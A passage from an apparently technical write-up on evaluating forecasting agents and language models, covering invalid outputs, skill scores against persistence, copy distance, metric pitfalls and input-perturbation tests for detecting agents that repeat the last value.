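| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
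| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% |

Invalid answers explain only a small part of the missing accuracy. If all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on the meetings had been valid, and the same share of valid answers had been correct, its overall accuracy would have been only about 28%.

An experiment with enforced schemas supports this. In all three models that Singh and colleagues tested this way, enforcement affected how many answers were valid but changed accuracy among valid answers by less than one point. Gemini's validity on the meetings rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and its value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%, while its accuracy among valid answers rose only from 27.6% to 28.2%.

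Models score higher when graded by field than by whole answer. GLM-4.7 got 83.0% of the text fields right, but only 52.6% of its answers matched the reference in every field. Since 97.2% of its answers were valid, about 45% were valid but wrong.

That rate is probably too high, because exact matching rejects some good answers. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference says "USA", and a correct list in a different order also loses marks. One example schema includes a free-text explanation, and two correct explanations would rarely have the same wording. Numerical tasks avoid most of these problems. Singh and colleagues also tested extraction, where the answer is usually already in the text, so their figures don't measure how often models fail to calculate.

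### Forecasts that cannot be scored

Forecasting agents make format errors, but they also produce correctly formatted forecasts with the wrong values. *TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a single language model and four agent systems, all using GPT-4o, on time series from retail, hospitals, electricity and a physical laboratory system. Many forecasts had the wrong number of steps, which accounted for more than 40% of the errors of AgentScope and nearly two-thirds of those of MetaGPT, both general-purpose agent frameworks. Other forecasts had the right form but enormous errors, for example because the values grew without limit.

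Weng and colleagues count both forecasts of the wrong length and well-formed forecasts with enormous errors as failures. An evaluator should keep the two apart, because only the wrong length breaks the schema. If the evaluator removes the forecasts with enormous errors before averaging, the agent's worst forecasts no longer affect its score.

The electricity results show that an average error can be misleading on its own. AgentScope had the lowest mean absolute error of the five systems, 0.28, but a success rate of 5.26%. CAMEL, another agent framework, had an error of 0.43 and a success rate of 34%. The benchmark has 50 forecasting tasks of this kind, so AgentScope's error is an average over about two or three forecasts.

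Averaging error over only the valid forecasts also favours an agent that returns invalid forecasts on the hardest tasks. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Agent A returns a valid forecast for every task, with an error of 1 on each easy task and 5 on each hard one. Agent B returns valid forecasts for all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones, with errors of 1.2 and 6. A reference forecast has errors of 2 and 8.

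| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error over the agent's own valid forecasts | 2.60 | 1.89 |
| Mean error over the 70 tasks that both completed | 1.57 | 1.89 |
| Mean error with the reference in place of invalid forecasts | 2.60 | 3.72 |
| Share of tasks with a valid forecast that beats the reference | 100% | 70% |

Agent B is worse on both easy and hard tasks, yet it has the lower error in the first row because 30 of its hard tasks are left out. On the tasks that both agents completed, A has the lower error. If many agents are compared, however, the set of tasks they all completed can be small and mostly easy.

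Counting an invalid forecast as a failure works well when the score is the share of tasks completed correctly. It works less easily with an average error, because a missing forecast has no error to average. The evaluator can assign a penalty, but the size of the penalty may determine how the agents rank.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on extracting data from emails. Adding an enforced schema to the prompt cut the number of failed answers from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values and surplus fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Fully correct answers fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646.

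To compare prompting methods, Tenckhoff and colleagues gave 10 points for a fully correct answer and deducted 1 for each wrong value or surplus field, 2 for each missing item and 15 for each failed answer. Across all models, the enforced schema scores 53,200 points and the prompt alone 34,026. If the deduction for a failed answer were 2 points instead of 15, the prompt alone would score higher, with 54,787 points to 53,434.

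Replacing an invalid answer with a reference forecast avoids an arbitrary penalty and keeps every task in the average. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) substitutes a naive forecast when an agent returns no valid forecast after all its attempts, so the agent gets no credit for beating the reference on that task. This affected at most 16 of 37,665 tasks for any language model, too few to change the results. But if a third of the forecasts were invalid, the average would largely reflect the reference.

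Substitution can also reward failure. If Agent B's missing forecasts would have had errors of 12, replacing them with a reference that has errors of 8 makes B look better than if it had submitted them. If the reference repeats the last value and the harness doesn't record the substitution, the evaluator will see flat forecasts and might blame the agent for taking a shortcut.

The safest approach is to report both an error score that covers every task and the number of failures. The event-forecasting benchmark *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) does this by replacing an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes while still counting it as a failure. It also reports missing forecasts. The time-series benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) lists each model's failures, including runs that exceeded the time limit, beside its accuracy scores.

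Enormous errors need a separate check because the metric may have inflated them. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes a series of Danish hydropower output that was almost always zero. The metric divided each model's error by the error of a simple seasonal forecast, which was about one billionth for this series. Two models that predicted a small positive amount therefore scored in the tens or hundreds of millions. This one series out of 47 raised the group's average about a millionfold. A median would have been much less sensitive to it, and checking the forecasts would have shown that the models were only slightly wrong.

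## Comparing a forecast with the last value repeated

An error score is hard to interpret without the error of a simple forecast on the same data. The persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, is a natural choice because it is easy to compute and is also the shortcut that appeared in the NASDAQ case. An evaluator needs separate measures for whether a forecast is more accurate than persistence and whether it just repeats the last value, since a forecast can be far from the last value and still be no more accurate than persistence.

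### Skill and copy distance

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome. With the forecast origin T and the horizon H as before,

MAE = (1/H) Σ |y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h)|, summed over h from 1 to H.

Call the persistence forecast's own error MAE₀. The skill score is then

Skill = 1 − MAE / MAE₀.

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as accurate as persistence has 0, and a less accurate one has a negative score. Copy distance measures how far the forecast moves away from the last value, on the same scale:

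Copy distance = [(1/H) Σ |ŷ(T+h) − y(T)|] / MAE₀.

Suppose the last value is 100, the series then rises by 2 at every step, and an agent returns the forecast in the fourth column.

| Step | Outcome | Persistence error | Agent's forecast | Agent's error | Gap from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 100.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 100.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 106 | 6 | 100.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
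| 4 | 108 | 8 | 100.2 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 110 | 10 | 100.3 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Mean | | 6 | | 5.82 | 0.18 |

The skill is 1 − 5.82/6 = 0.03, and the copy distance is 0.18/6 = 0.03. A program that looked for exact copies would miss this forecast because the agent never wrote 100, and one that checked only whether the forecast rises would pass it.

The size of the skill score, positive or negative, cannot exceed the copy distance. If a forecast is 0.18 away from persistence on average, its error can differ from the persistence error by at most 0.18. But a large copy distance does not guarantee a good forecast. The forecast 98, 96, 94, 92, 90 moves away from 100 as fast as the series does but in the wrong direction, so it has a copy distance of 1 and a skill of −1. A perfect forecast has the same copy distance and a skill of 1.

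Copy distance has the drawback that MAE₀ depends on what happened after the forecast. A flat forecast of 101 has a copy distance of 0.1 if the series moves 10 away from 100 on average, and 1 if it moves only 1 away. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the gap by the average step in the history, which is available before the outcome. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses the same denominator:

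MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = [1/(T−1)] Σ |y(t) − y(t−1)|, summed over t from 2 to T.

If the history in the example was 90, 92, 94, 96, 98, 100, then Q is 2, the agent's MASE is 2.91 and the MASE of persistence is 3. Q is the average error of persistence one step ahead, and errors usually grow with the horizon. Over several steps, a forecast can therefore have a MASE well above 1 and still beat persistence, though readers sometimes treat 1 as the threshold. MASE still works when the future is flat and MAE₀ is zero. It breaks down when the history is almost constant, which is why the metric for the Danish hydropower series produced scores in the millions.

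### Other simple references

Persistence is one of several forecasts that anyone can produce without fitting a model.

| Reference | Forecast for step h | Where it does well |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | y(T) | Series that wander without a clear direction |
| Seasonal naive | The value at the same point in the last observed season | Regular daily, weekly or yearly cycles |
| Drift | y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(1)] / (T − 1) | Steady trends |
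| Historical mean | The average of all observed values | Series that keep returning to a stable level |

The choice of baseline can change the verdict on an agent. With the history 90 to 100, the historical mean is 95 and its forecast error is 11. Against this baseline, the near-copy in the example has a skill of 0.47, which looks good. The drift forecast gets all five values right, so the near-copy is worse than the drift forecast, although the skill score is undefined here because its denominator, the drift forecast's error, is zero.

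Suppose a series varies around a stable level with variance σ², and values h steps apart have correlation ρ. Repeating the last value to forecast h steps ahead gives an expected squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), while forecasting the mean gives σ². The last value is therefore harder to beat than the mean only if ρ is above 0.5.

*Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales* (Ahnaf and Sarkar, 2026) tests forecasts of an index that compares the balance of rainfall and evaporation over several months with what is normal for the season. Consecutive monthly values of the 12-month index share 11 months of data, so they are bound to be similar. For this index, the selected model scored 0.872 on a measure that compares a forecast's squared error with that of always predicting the mean. That is a high score, but persistence scored 0.850,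 so the model's squared error was only about 15% lower than that of persistence.

When the 3-month index is forecast three months ahead, the last value and the target have no months in common. In this case XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a skill of 0.439 against persistence, the highest in the study, but detected none of the 119 drought months. If values three months apart are uncorrelated, always forecasting the average would have a skill of about 0.5 when skill is calculated from the mean squared error, or 0.29 when it is calculated from the square root of that error. Much of XGBoost's score could therefore have come from forecasting values near the average, which would also explain why it missed the droughts.

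A sensible procedure is to calculate all four references on an earlier part of the series and adopt the one with the lowest error. Picking the best after seeing the outcomes would be unfair to the agent, because one of four forecasts is likely to do well by luck. Persistence is worth reporting even if another reference is adopted, because it is a known shortcut. The evaluator can also measure how far the agent's forecast is from each of the other references, to detect an agent that copied last week's values or predicted the average.

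### A score without a reference

Some benchmarks report a score that includes no reference forecast. EywaBench, the benchmark that contains the NASDAQ case, converts each numerical forecast into a utility between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues calculate it from two relative errors, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) and the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE):

sMAPE = the average of 2|y − ŷ| / max(|y| + |ŷ|, 0.01) over all steps

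MAAPE = the average of arctan(|y − ŷ| / |y|) over the steps where |y| is above 0.01

Utility = 1 − ½ × [sMAPE / 2 + MAAPE / (π/2)]

sMAPE is at most 2 and MAAPE is at most π/2, so dividing each by its maximum puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step can add only a limited amount to the total, so one enormous error can't dominate the score.

But both errors are relative to the size of the values, so the utility depends on where zero lies. In the example, repeating 100 five times has a utility of about 0.968. If we subtract 100 from every number, the outcomes become 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the forecast becomes 0. Every term of sMAPE is then 2 and every arctangent is π/4, so the utility falls to 1 − ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.25, even though the forecast misses by the same amounts and its skill is still 0.

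The subtraction can change which of two forecasts has the higher utility. Suppose the outcomes are 101 and 110, forecast A is 101 and 104, and forecast B is 103 and 110. B has the lower mean absolute error, 1 against 3, and the higher utility, 0.994 against 0.984. After subtracting 100 from the outcomes and forecasts, A's utility is 0.81 and B's is 0.70, because B's error of 2 is now twice the first outcome, which has become 1.

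Li and colleagues standardised the NASDAQ values, which usually puts zero inside the range of the data. A reader cannot work out from the agent's score of 0.605 alone how large its errors were or whether it beat persistence. Many forecasts would have earned the same score, so the score is not evidence of copying.

The agent returned the last value ten times, so its score of 0.605 is the utility of a persistence forecast on that series. The agent connected to Chronos scored 0.701, which beats persistence by this measure. The two utilities do not give the improvement in mean absolute error, and a different zero point might have changed their order. Li and colleagues' main results include no persistence forecast, so readers cannot make the same comparison for the rest of the benchmark's 82 time-series tasks.

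### When the last value is the best forecast

Repeating the last value is sometimes the right answer. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1),

where the steps have mean zero and variance σ² and are independent of everything before them. Let c be any forecast for h steps ahead. Given the past, its expected squared error is

E[(y(T+h) − c)²] = hσ² + (c − y(T))².

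No forecaster can reduce the first term. The second is zero only when c equals the last value, so the best forecast at every horizon is the last value. Repeating the last value is also best for absolute error if upward and downward steps are equally likely and similar in size.

Looking for a trend in such a series makes the forecast worse. The drift method, which extends the average past step, adds h²σ²/(T − 1) to the expected squared error. With 50 observations and a ten-step horizon, as in the NASDAQ task, this raises the total expected squared error by about 14%. If the series has a true average step of μ, persistence adds h²μ² to its expected squared error. With 50 observations, the drift method is therefore better only if μ is larger than σ/7. For a share index, the average daily rise is usually much smaller than σ/7.

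Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026) similarly note in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* that repeating the last value outperforms richer models on short, noisy series, because richer models tend to fit noise unless credible outside information anchors them. Their data are yearly counts of new students at one university, with only 19 values per series.

Matching persistence on a random walk therefore doesn't show whether an agent calculated anything. On a series with a clear trend, a match is stronger evidence of copying. In the worked example, the history rose by exactly 2 at every step, so nothing in the data would have led a sound statistical method to keep its forecast near 100.

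Asking for a range as well as a single value makes a random walk a more informative test. If the steps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an 80% range should extend 1.28 on either side of the last value for the next step and 4.05 for the tenth. To produce these ranges, the agent has to estimate the typical step size from the history and widen the range in proportion to the square root of the number of steps ahead, neither of which it could do just by copying the last value.

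### Reading copying and skill together

An evaluator should set the cut-off for a near-copy, such as a copy distance of 0.05, before the run. Forecasts then fall into four cases, depending on whether they are near-copies and whether they have skill.

| Copy distance | Skill | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Near zero | The forecast is practically persistence | Whether the agent copied by default or found nothing better |
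| Small | Small but positive on many series | The slight departures tend to go the right way | Whether they come from the data, from recall or from a general habit such as expecting growth |
| Large | Positive | The agent did something other than repeat the last value, and it helped | Whether a fixed pattern or another simple reference would do as well |
| Large | Zero or negative | The forecast is not a copy and is no more accurate than one | Whether the agent guessed or used a sound method that did not suit the series |

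The worked example, with 0.03 on both measures, could belong in either of the first two rows, and one series is not enough to decide between them.

### Language models forecasting training runs

Language models can beat persistence by a wide margin when they answer from text alone. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public training runs of other AI models and asked language models to forecast how training would go. A training run produces a curve, such as a loss that falls as the model's errors shrink or a reward that rises as the model improves at a task. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and forecast the curve at eight later points, from 30% to 100%.

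In the main comparison, the language models also saw the run's settings, a description and excerpts of its code. They answered in a single response without tools. At each point they gave a median and an 80% range. The main score uses the median.

For every run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's mean absolute error by that of persistence. They then subtract the geometric mean of these ratios from 1 to get the skill. In their example, a forecaster has an error of 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, and persistence has 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is 0.61, and the skill is 0.39. If the errors were summed across runs before dividing, the ratio would be 0.35/0.40 and the skill would be 0.125.

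The geometric mean keeps a run with large units from dominating, but a single near-perfect forecast can still dominate. An agent that has a ratio of 0.01 on one run and only repeats the last value on another would have a skill of 0.90 across the two. Publishing the individual ratios as well is safer.

The table gives the skill of several forecasters. The loss curves come from pretraining and fine-tuning. The last column covers reinforcement learning, where most of the curves show rewards. LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves.

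| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5, curve only | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Average shape of past runs | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 did well on loss curves even when given only ten numbers, so language-only agents do not always repeat the last value. Chronos-2, a newer version of the model in the NASDAQ case, did much worse. However, the comparison puts Chronos-2 at a disadvantage because it processes input in blocks of 16 values, and the researchers had to interpolate the ten numbers to 91 values.

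Persistence is easy to beat on loss curves, since the loss usually keeps falling. The "average shape" forecast multiplies the last value by a fixed set of ratios from earlier runs. It uses none of the curve's other nine values, yet it has a skill of 0.50. An agent that had learned how far losses typically fall could score as well without examining the particular run. The best language models scored higher, so they probably used more of the curve, but a positive skill score alone would not have shown this.

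Rewards are noisier, and the last value is harder to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro's negative score came from forecasting too much improvement. Its forecasts were slightly too high at 30% of the run and far too high by the end. On 30 runs in which the reward kept rising, it was the only model whose forecasts were not significantly too low. A negative skill score can thus come from a consistent assumption that is wrong for most of the test set.

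When the data are noisy, the error from repeating the last value also depends on how the evaluator defines that value. Zhao and colleagues used an average over the latest 2% of the training budget for 96 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs and a single logged point for the other 54. If values fluctuate independently around a fixed level with variance σ², the expected squared error is 2σ² when repeating a single value and 1.1σ² when repeating the average of ten. An agent could therefore beat the single point just by averaging recent values.

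In 17 of the reinforcement-learning runs, the value stayed constant after the last observation. Persistence has zero error on these runs, so the ratio is undefined, and Zhao and colleagues exclude them from every forecaster's score. Excluding them is better than dividing by an arbitrary small number, but it removes the runs on which copying was exactly right. With the full information, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the constant value exactly on 16 of the 17 runs and Claude Opus 5 on 10. The skill score therefore reflects neither Sol's 16 exact forecasts nor Opus's seven misses.

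An agent that always repeated the last value would have been right on all 17 excluded runs, where the series was constant, but its skill on the other 133 would have been 0. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the last value on nearly all the constant runs and improved on it in the others, with a skill of 0.35. This is what one would expect from a forecaster that responds to the data.

Invalid forecasts can also affect the comparison. Zhao and colleagues leave them out of the main scores. When they instead counted each one as a copy of the last value, Gemini 3.8 Flash's skill on loss curves, given only the curve, fell from 0.60 to 0.48. For five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the scores changed by at most 0.01.

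The same models did not beat persistence on a different kind of curve. Zhao and colleagues gave them records of AI research agents at work, each showing the best result the agent had achieved so far. Such a curve changes in steps, with long flat stretches between them, and the models often forecast gains that did not occur. On single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 had −0.05, with wide uncertainty intervals that included zero. A good score on loss curves is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast other series well.

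### Forecasting from many starting points

A forecast from a single starting point can look good or bad because the last value happened to be unusual. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using many starting points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SciExam for ENSO*, which tests climate models that agents build. The El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) is an irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide. The agents have six hours and observations from 1980 to 2014. Hidden graders then run each model from starting months in 2015–2024 and compare its forecasts, one to 12 months ahead, with persistence.

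The persistence forecast here repeats the last anomaly, the departure from what is normal for the month. Suppose the sea surface is 28 °C in March, when 27 °C is normal, and the normal value for June is 26 °C. Repeating the anomaly gives 27 °C for June, while repeating the temperature gives 28 °C. The anomaly forecast already includes the seasonal cycle, so an agent cannot beat it merely by predicting that June will be cooler than March.

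Zhang and colleagues also scored a published climate model, which got 0.157 out of 1 for prediction. The nine agent-built models they analysed in detail got between 0.183 and 0.306. But the published model reproduced the general statistics of ENSO best, scoring 0.727, so realistic long-run behaviour did not guarantee good forecasts. Its developers had used observations from the test years but had not tuned it to this scoring system.

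The best overall system, Claude Fable 5.1, built a model whose forecasts correlated with the observed temperatures more strongly than persistence did at all 12 lead times. But correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts, so halving every predicted anomaly would change the mean absolute error and leave the correlation the same.

The graders produce the forecasts by running the agent's program, so we know a program calculated them. Persistence is still a useful reference, because a submitted model could just hold the anomalies constant. Recall of the historical record also seems unlikely to explain the results, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model with a few dozen coefficients cannot store it. When they hid the calendar years from Claude Fable 5.1, its final model scored 0.463 overall, compared with 0.515 in the normal run. They ran each version only once, so the difference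 could be due to chance.

The number of starting points can change the conclusion about a method. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) forecast PM10, the concentration of small airborne particles, at a station in Elche, Spain. They first trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. Its skill against persistence was between 0.231 and 0.299 at every horizon from one to seven days.

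They then moved the forecast origin forward month by month through 2020–2023, retraining XGBoost each time on only the data available by then. Over these 47 rounds, its average skill was −0.192 one day ahead and about zero two to four days ahead. It was clearly positive only at five to seven days, at 0.067 to 0.137. SARIMA, a classical statistical method that models trends and seasonal cycles, had positive average skill at every horizon, rising from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six.

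García Crespi and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but they report no score for SARIMA on the single split, so the results show a reversal only between XGBoost and persistence. The monthly rounds also covered more years, and the early rounds had less training data. Some of the drop may come from those differences rather than the number of origins. Still, the one-day result is hard to dismiss, because XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 rounds.

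Averaging skill scores over rounds can be misleading because it gives a large weight to rounds in which persistence was nearly right. Suppose a model has an error of 4 in one month and 5 in another, while persistence has errors of 2 and 10. The monthly skills are −1 and 0.5, which average −0.25. The pooled skill, calculated from the total errors of 9 and 12, is 0.25. An evaluator can report the pooled skill together with the share of rounds in which the forecast beat persistence.

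García Crespi and colleagues also define a "predictability horizon" as the longest horizon with positive skill. By that definition, XGBoost has a predictability horizon of seven days in the monthly test, even though it fails at one day. They caution against using this number alone, and a table of skill at each horizon would show such failures.

The same procedure works for a language-model agent. At each origin, the evaluator starts a fresh session, so the agent cannot carry over outcomes from another session, and gives it only the data up to that date. The evaluator records the agent's error, the persistence error and the copy distance at each horizon. Each origin requires a separate run, and closely spaced origins provide less evidence than the same number of widely spaced ones because their forecast periods overlap.

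Copy distance is especially useful when compared across forecast origins. An agent that always repeats the last value has a copy distance of zero at every origin, even after a steep climb. A careful forecaster would stay near the last value when the history had no clear pattern and move away from it when it had one. On a real series, however, the evaluator can seldom be sure which departures the data justified.

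## Changing the input to see whether the answer follows

An evaluator who constructs a series knows how it should continue, so they can tell whether a flat forecast was justified. The most useful series are diagnostic inputs, on which a shortcut and the required calculation give clearly different answers. The evaluator can also change one part of an input at a time and check whether the agent's answer changes as the correct answer does.

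Researchers built test items to make shortcuts fail before there were language-model agents. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. A model can often get this right by answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule correctly gives "yes" for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "yes" when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply the second.

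McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for this rule and two narrower ones, and used them to generate 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules gave the right answer for only half of the pairs. Four models, including BERT, one of the best at the time, had scored well on the standard test. On the new pairs, they were nearly always right where a rule worked, but in most cases less than 10% accurate where it failed.

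A model that merely found the items hard would have scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so scores near zero suggest that the models were following the rules or something close to them. In forecasting, the equivalent is a series on which the shortcut gives one definite wrong number. If the right answer is 16 and persistence gives 18, an agent that answers 18 on many such series is probably repeating the last value. Answers scattered between 10 and 25 would suggest a different problem.

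Training did little to correct the models' word-matching rule, since 2,158 examples in the data supported it and only 261 contradicted it. Adding examples like the new ones to the training data made the errors less severe. A model may likewise have trained on published series, so an evaluator should generate fresh ones for each test.

### Series with a known continuation

The table shows four simple series and the next three values under the true rule and under three shortcuts.

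| Pattern | History | True continuation | Last value repeated | Last step repeated | Last cycle repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 20, 22, 24 | 18, 18, 18 | 20, 22, 24 | No cycle |
| Cycle | 5, 9, 1, 5, 9, 1 | 5, 9, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −7, −15, −23 | 5, 9, 1 |
| Cycle on a trend | 3, 8, 4, 6, 11, 7, 9, 14, 10 | 12, 17, 13 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 2, −2 | 9, 14, 10 |
| Decay to a level | 84, 52, 36, 28 | 24, 22, 21 | 28, 28, 28 | 20, 12, 4 | No cycle |

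The last series could be the temperature of a drink that loses half of its excess heat between readings in a 20 °C room. Repeating the last step would soon make the drink colder than the room. None of the three shortcuts gets all four series right.

Epidemic models are also useful, but they need more care. In the standard SIR model, S people are susceptible, I are infected and R have recovered, out of a population of N. At each step,

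new infections = βSI/N, and recoveries = γI.

Infections grow as long as βS/N is larger than γ. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections multiply by about 1 + β − γ per step. They grow by about 25% per step both with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 and with β = 0.35 and γ = 0.10. But the first epidemic peaks when 50% of the population is still susceptible, and the second when 29% is. An agent that sees only the early growth therefore cannot calculate the peak. The evaluator has to supply the recovery rate γ and the population size N, or show enough of the curve for the agent to see growth slowing.

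Once an agent can handle clean series, the evaluator can add noise in steps. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) does this with series that combine a trend, a fixed seasonal pattern and random noise at one of three levels. The trend is flat, linear, exponential or damped (it rises and then levels off). Each combination has 12 random versions, and each method forecasts 24 steps ahead. The paper compares the forecasts with the true continuation without noise, so random noise in the final values doesn't count against a method.

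The main measure is the slope-tracking ratio, the slope of the forecast divided by the true slope. It is 1 for a forecast that rises at the right rate and 0 for a flat one. A forecast that rises by 0.5 per step when the series rises by 2 has a ratio of 0.25. The ratio is undefined for a flat series, and it does not measure errors in level, so a forecast that is 50 too high throughout can still have a ratio of 1.

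Noise also changes what counts as a good answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a slope fitted to five points has a standard error of σ/√10. When σ = 1, a true slope of 2 is more than six standard errors from zero, so a flat forecast is hard to justify. When σ = 5, the same slope is 1.3 standard errors from zero, and a careful forecaster might well predict no change.

### One change at a time

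Consider the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 again. The forecast from a straight line fitted by least squares is a weighted sum of the five observations:

ŷ(6) = −0.4 y(1) − 0.1 y(2) + 0.2 y(3) + 0.5 y(4) + 0.8 y(5).

The weights add up to 1. The first two are negative because raising the early values makes the line less steep. Changing one observation by some amount moves the forecast by that amount times its weight. The table shows how this rule and four simpler ones respond to different changes. Drift extends the average step between the first and last values.

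| Input | Persistence | Mean | Last step repeated | Drift | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 18 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First value raised by 10 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 17.5 | 16 |
| Last value raised by 10 | 28 | 16 | 40 | 32.5 | 28 |
| First four shuffled: 14, 10, 16, 12, 18 | 18 | 14 | 24 | 19 | 17 |
| 100 added to every value | 118 | 114 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Every value multiplied by 3 | 54 | 42 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

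**Early values.** Raising the first value by 10 moves the line's forecast from 20 to 16 and leaves persistence at 18. It also separates the line from the two other trend rules; all three rules gave 20 on the original series. But 20, 12, 14, 16, 18 looks like a steady rise with a recording error at the start, and an analyst who discarded the first value would answer 20, the same as an agent that only extends the last step. The evaluator can avoid this by reversing the whole trend and keeping the last value, as in 26, 24, 22, 20, 18. Any reasonable trend method then predicts 16, and persistence still gives 18.

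When the last value is raised by 10, the fitted line and persistence both give 28, so that change alone cannot show which one the agent used. It can still reveal an agent that ignores the data, because that agent's answer would not change.

Shuffling the first four values changes the line's forecast to 17 but leaves the persistence forecast, which copies the last value, at 18. Shuffling all five usually puts a new value last, which changes the persistence forecast too, so an agent that only copies the last value can look sensitive to the order of the data. The mean is the same after any shuffle.

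**Level and scale.** Adding 100 to every value should add 100 to the forecast, and tripling every value should triple it. All five rules in the table satisfy both conditions, so these changes do not detect persistence. They are better at detecting recalled values and answers that depend on how the digits look. Some sound methods, such as those based on percentage growth, fail the first condition, because a rise from 10 to 12 is 20% but a rise from 110 to 112 is under 2%. Scaling leaves the percentages unchanged.

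Converting the series from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes its level and scale, giving 50, 53.6, 57.2, 60.8, 64.4. The line should then predict 68 °F, which is 20 °C. An agent that predicts 20 °C in one version and 64.4 °F in the other has used a different method for each.

If the observations are equally spaced and the task gives no other context, moving all the dates from 2005 to 2030 should not change either forecast. Moving them from July to January could, because a forecast of something like ice-cream sales ought to depend on the month, so it is safer to change only the year.

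Software testers have long used similar checks, called metamorphic testing. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the tester checks a relation between several outputs instead of comparing each with a known right answer. The method therefore also suits real series, where the correct forecast is unknown. For example, converting sales figures from pounds to pence should multiply the forecast for next month's sales by 100.

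The evaluator can also change each observation in turn and divide the change in the forecast by the change in the input. If the forecast is a weighted sum, this recovers the weights. Persistence would give 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the fitted line would give the five weights above. But many good methods are not weighted sums. A program that chooses between a trend and a flat forecast may switch from one to the other after a small change in the input, so irregular weights don't prove that the answer was guessed.

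### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the answer can change even when the input does not. Suppose an agent's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3. If each version of the prompt is run once, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 4.2, which is larger than the change of 4 expected from raising the first value. If each version is run 20 times, with a new session for every run, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.95, and a change of 4 is easy to detect.

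Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, may not be enough. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that doing so had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 3.5, so they ran each query 10 times and averaged the answers.

An average can hide a mixture of methods. Suppose an agent fits a line in half of its runs and repeats the last value in the other half, and its answers to the original series average 19. After the first value is raised by 10, they average 17. This looks like a weak response to the first value, but a list of the answers would show two clusters, only one of which changed.

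Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, compare the whole distributions of answers from two versions of a prompt by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative shares. They then pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and measure the gap again, repeating this 10,000 times. If few of the random gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

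### Answers that change too much

An answer can change too much with the input as well as too little. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to all five observations, the fitted line's next forecast varies with standard deviation 1.05σ, which is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Noise of 0.1 should therefore move the forecast by about 0.1. If the agent's answer moves by 3, and repeated runs don't vary that much, the agent is not fitting that line.

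*Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports such overreactions. The researchers asked models to continue series written as text, including some generated from mathematical functions and scaled between 0 and 1. GPT-4 continued the clean functions almost perfectly, but its errors became much larger when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of just 0.001.

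They also added noise to real series. The table gives the mean absolute errors of three language models and a linear model trained only on the sequence it had to continue.

| Model | Original data | Random noise | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 |
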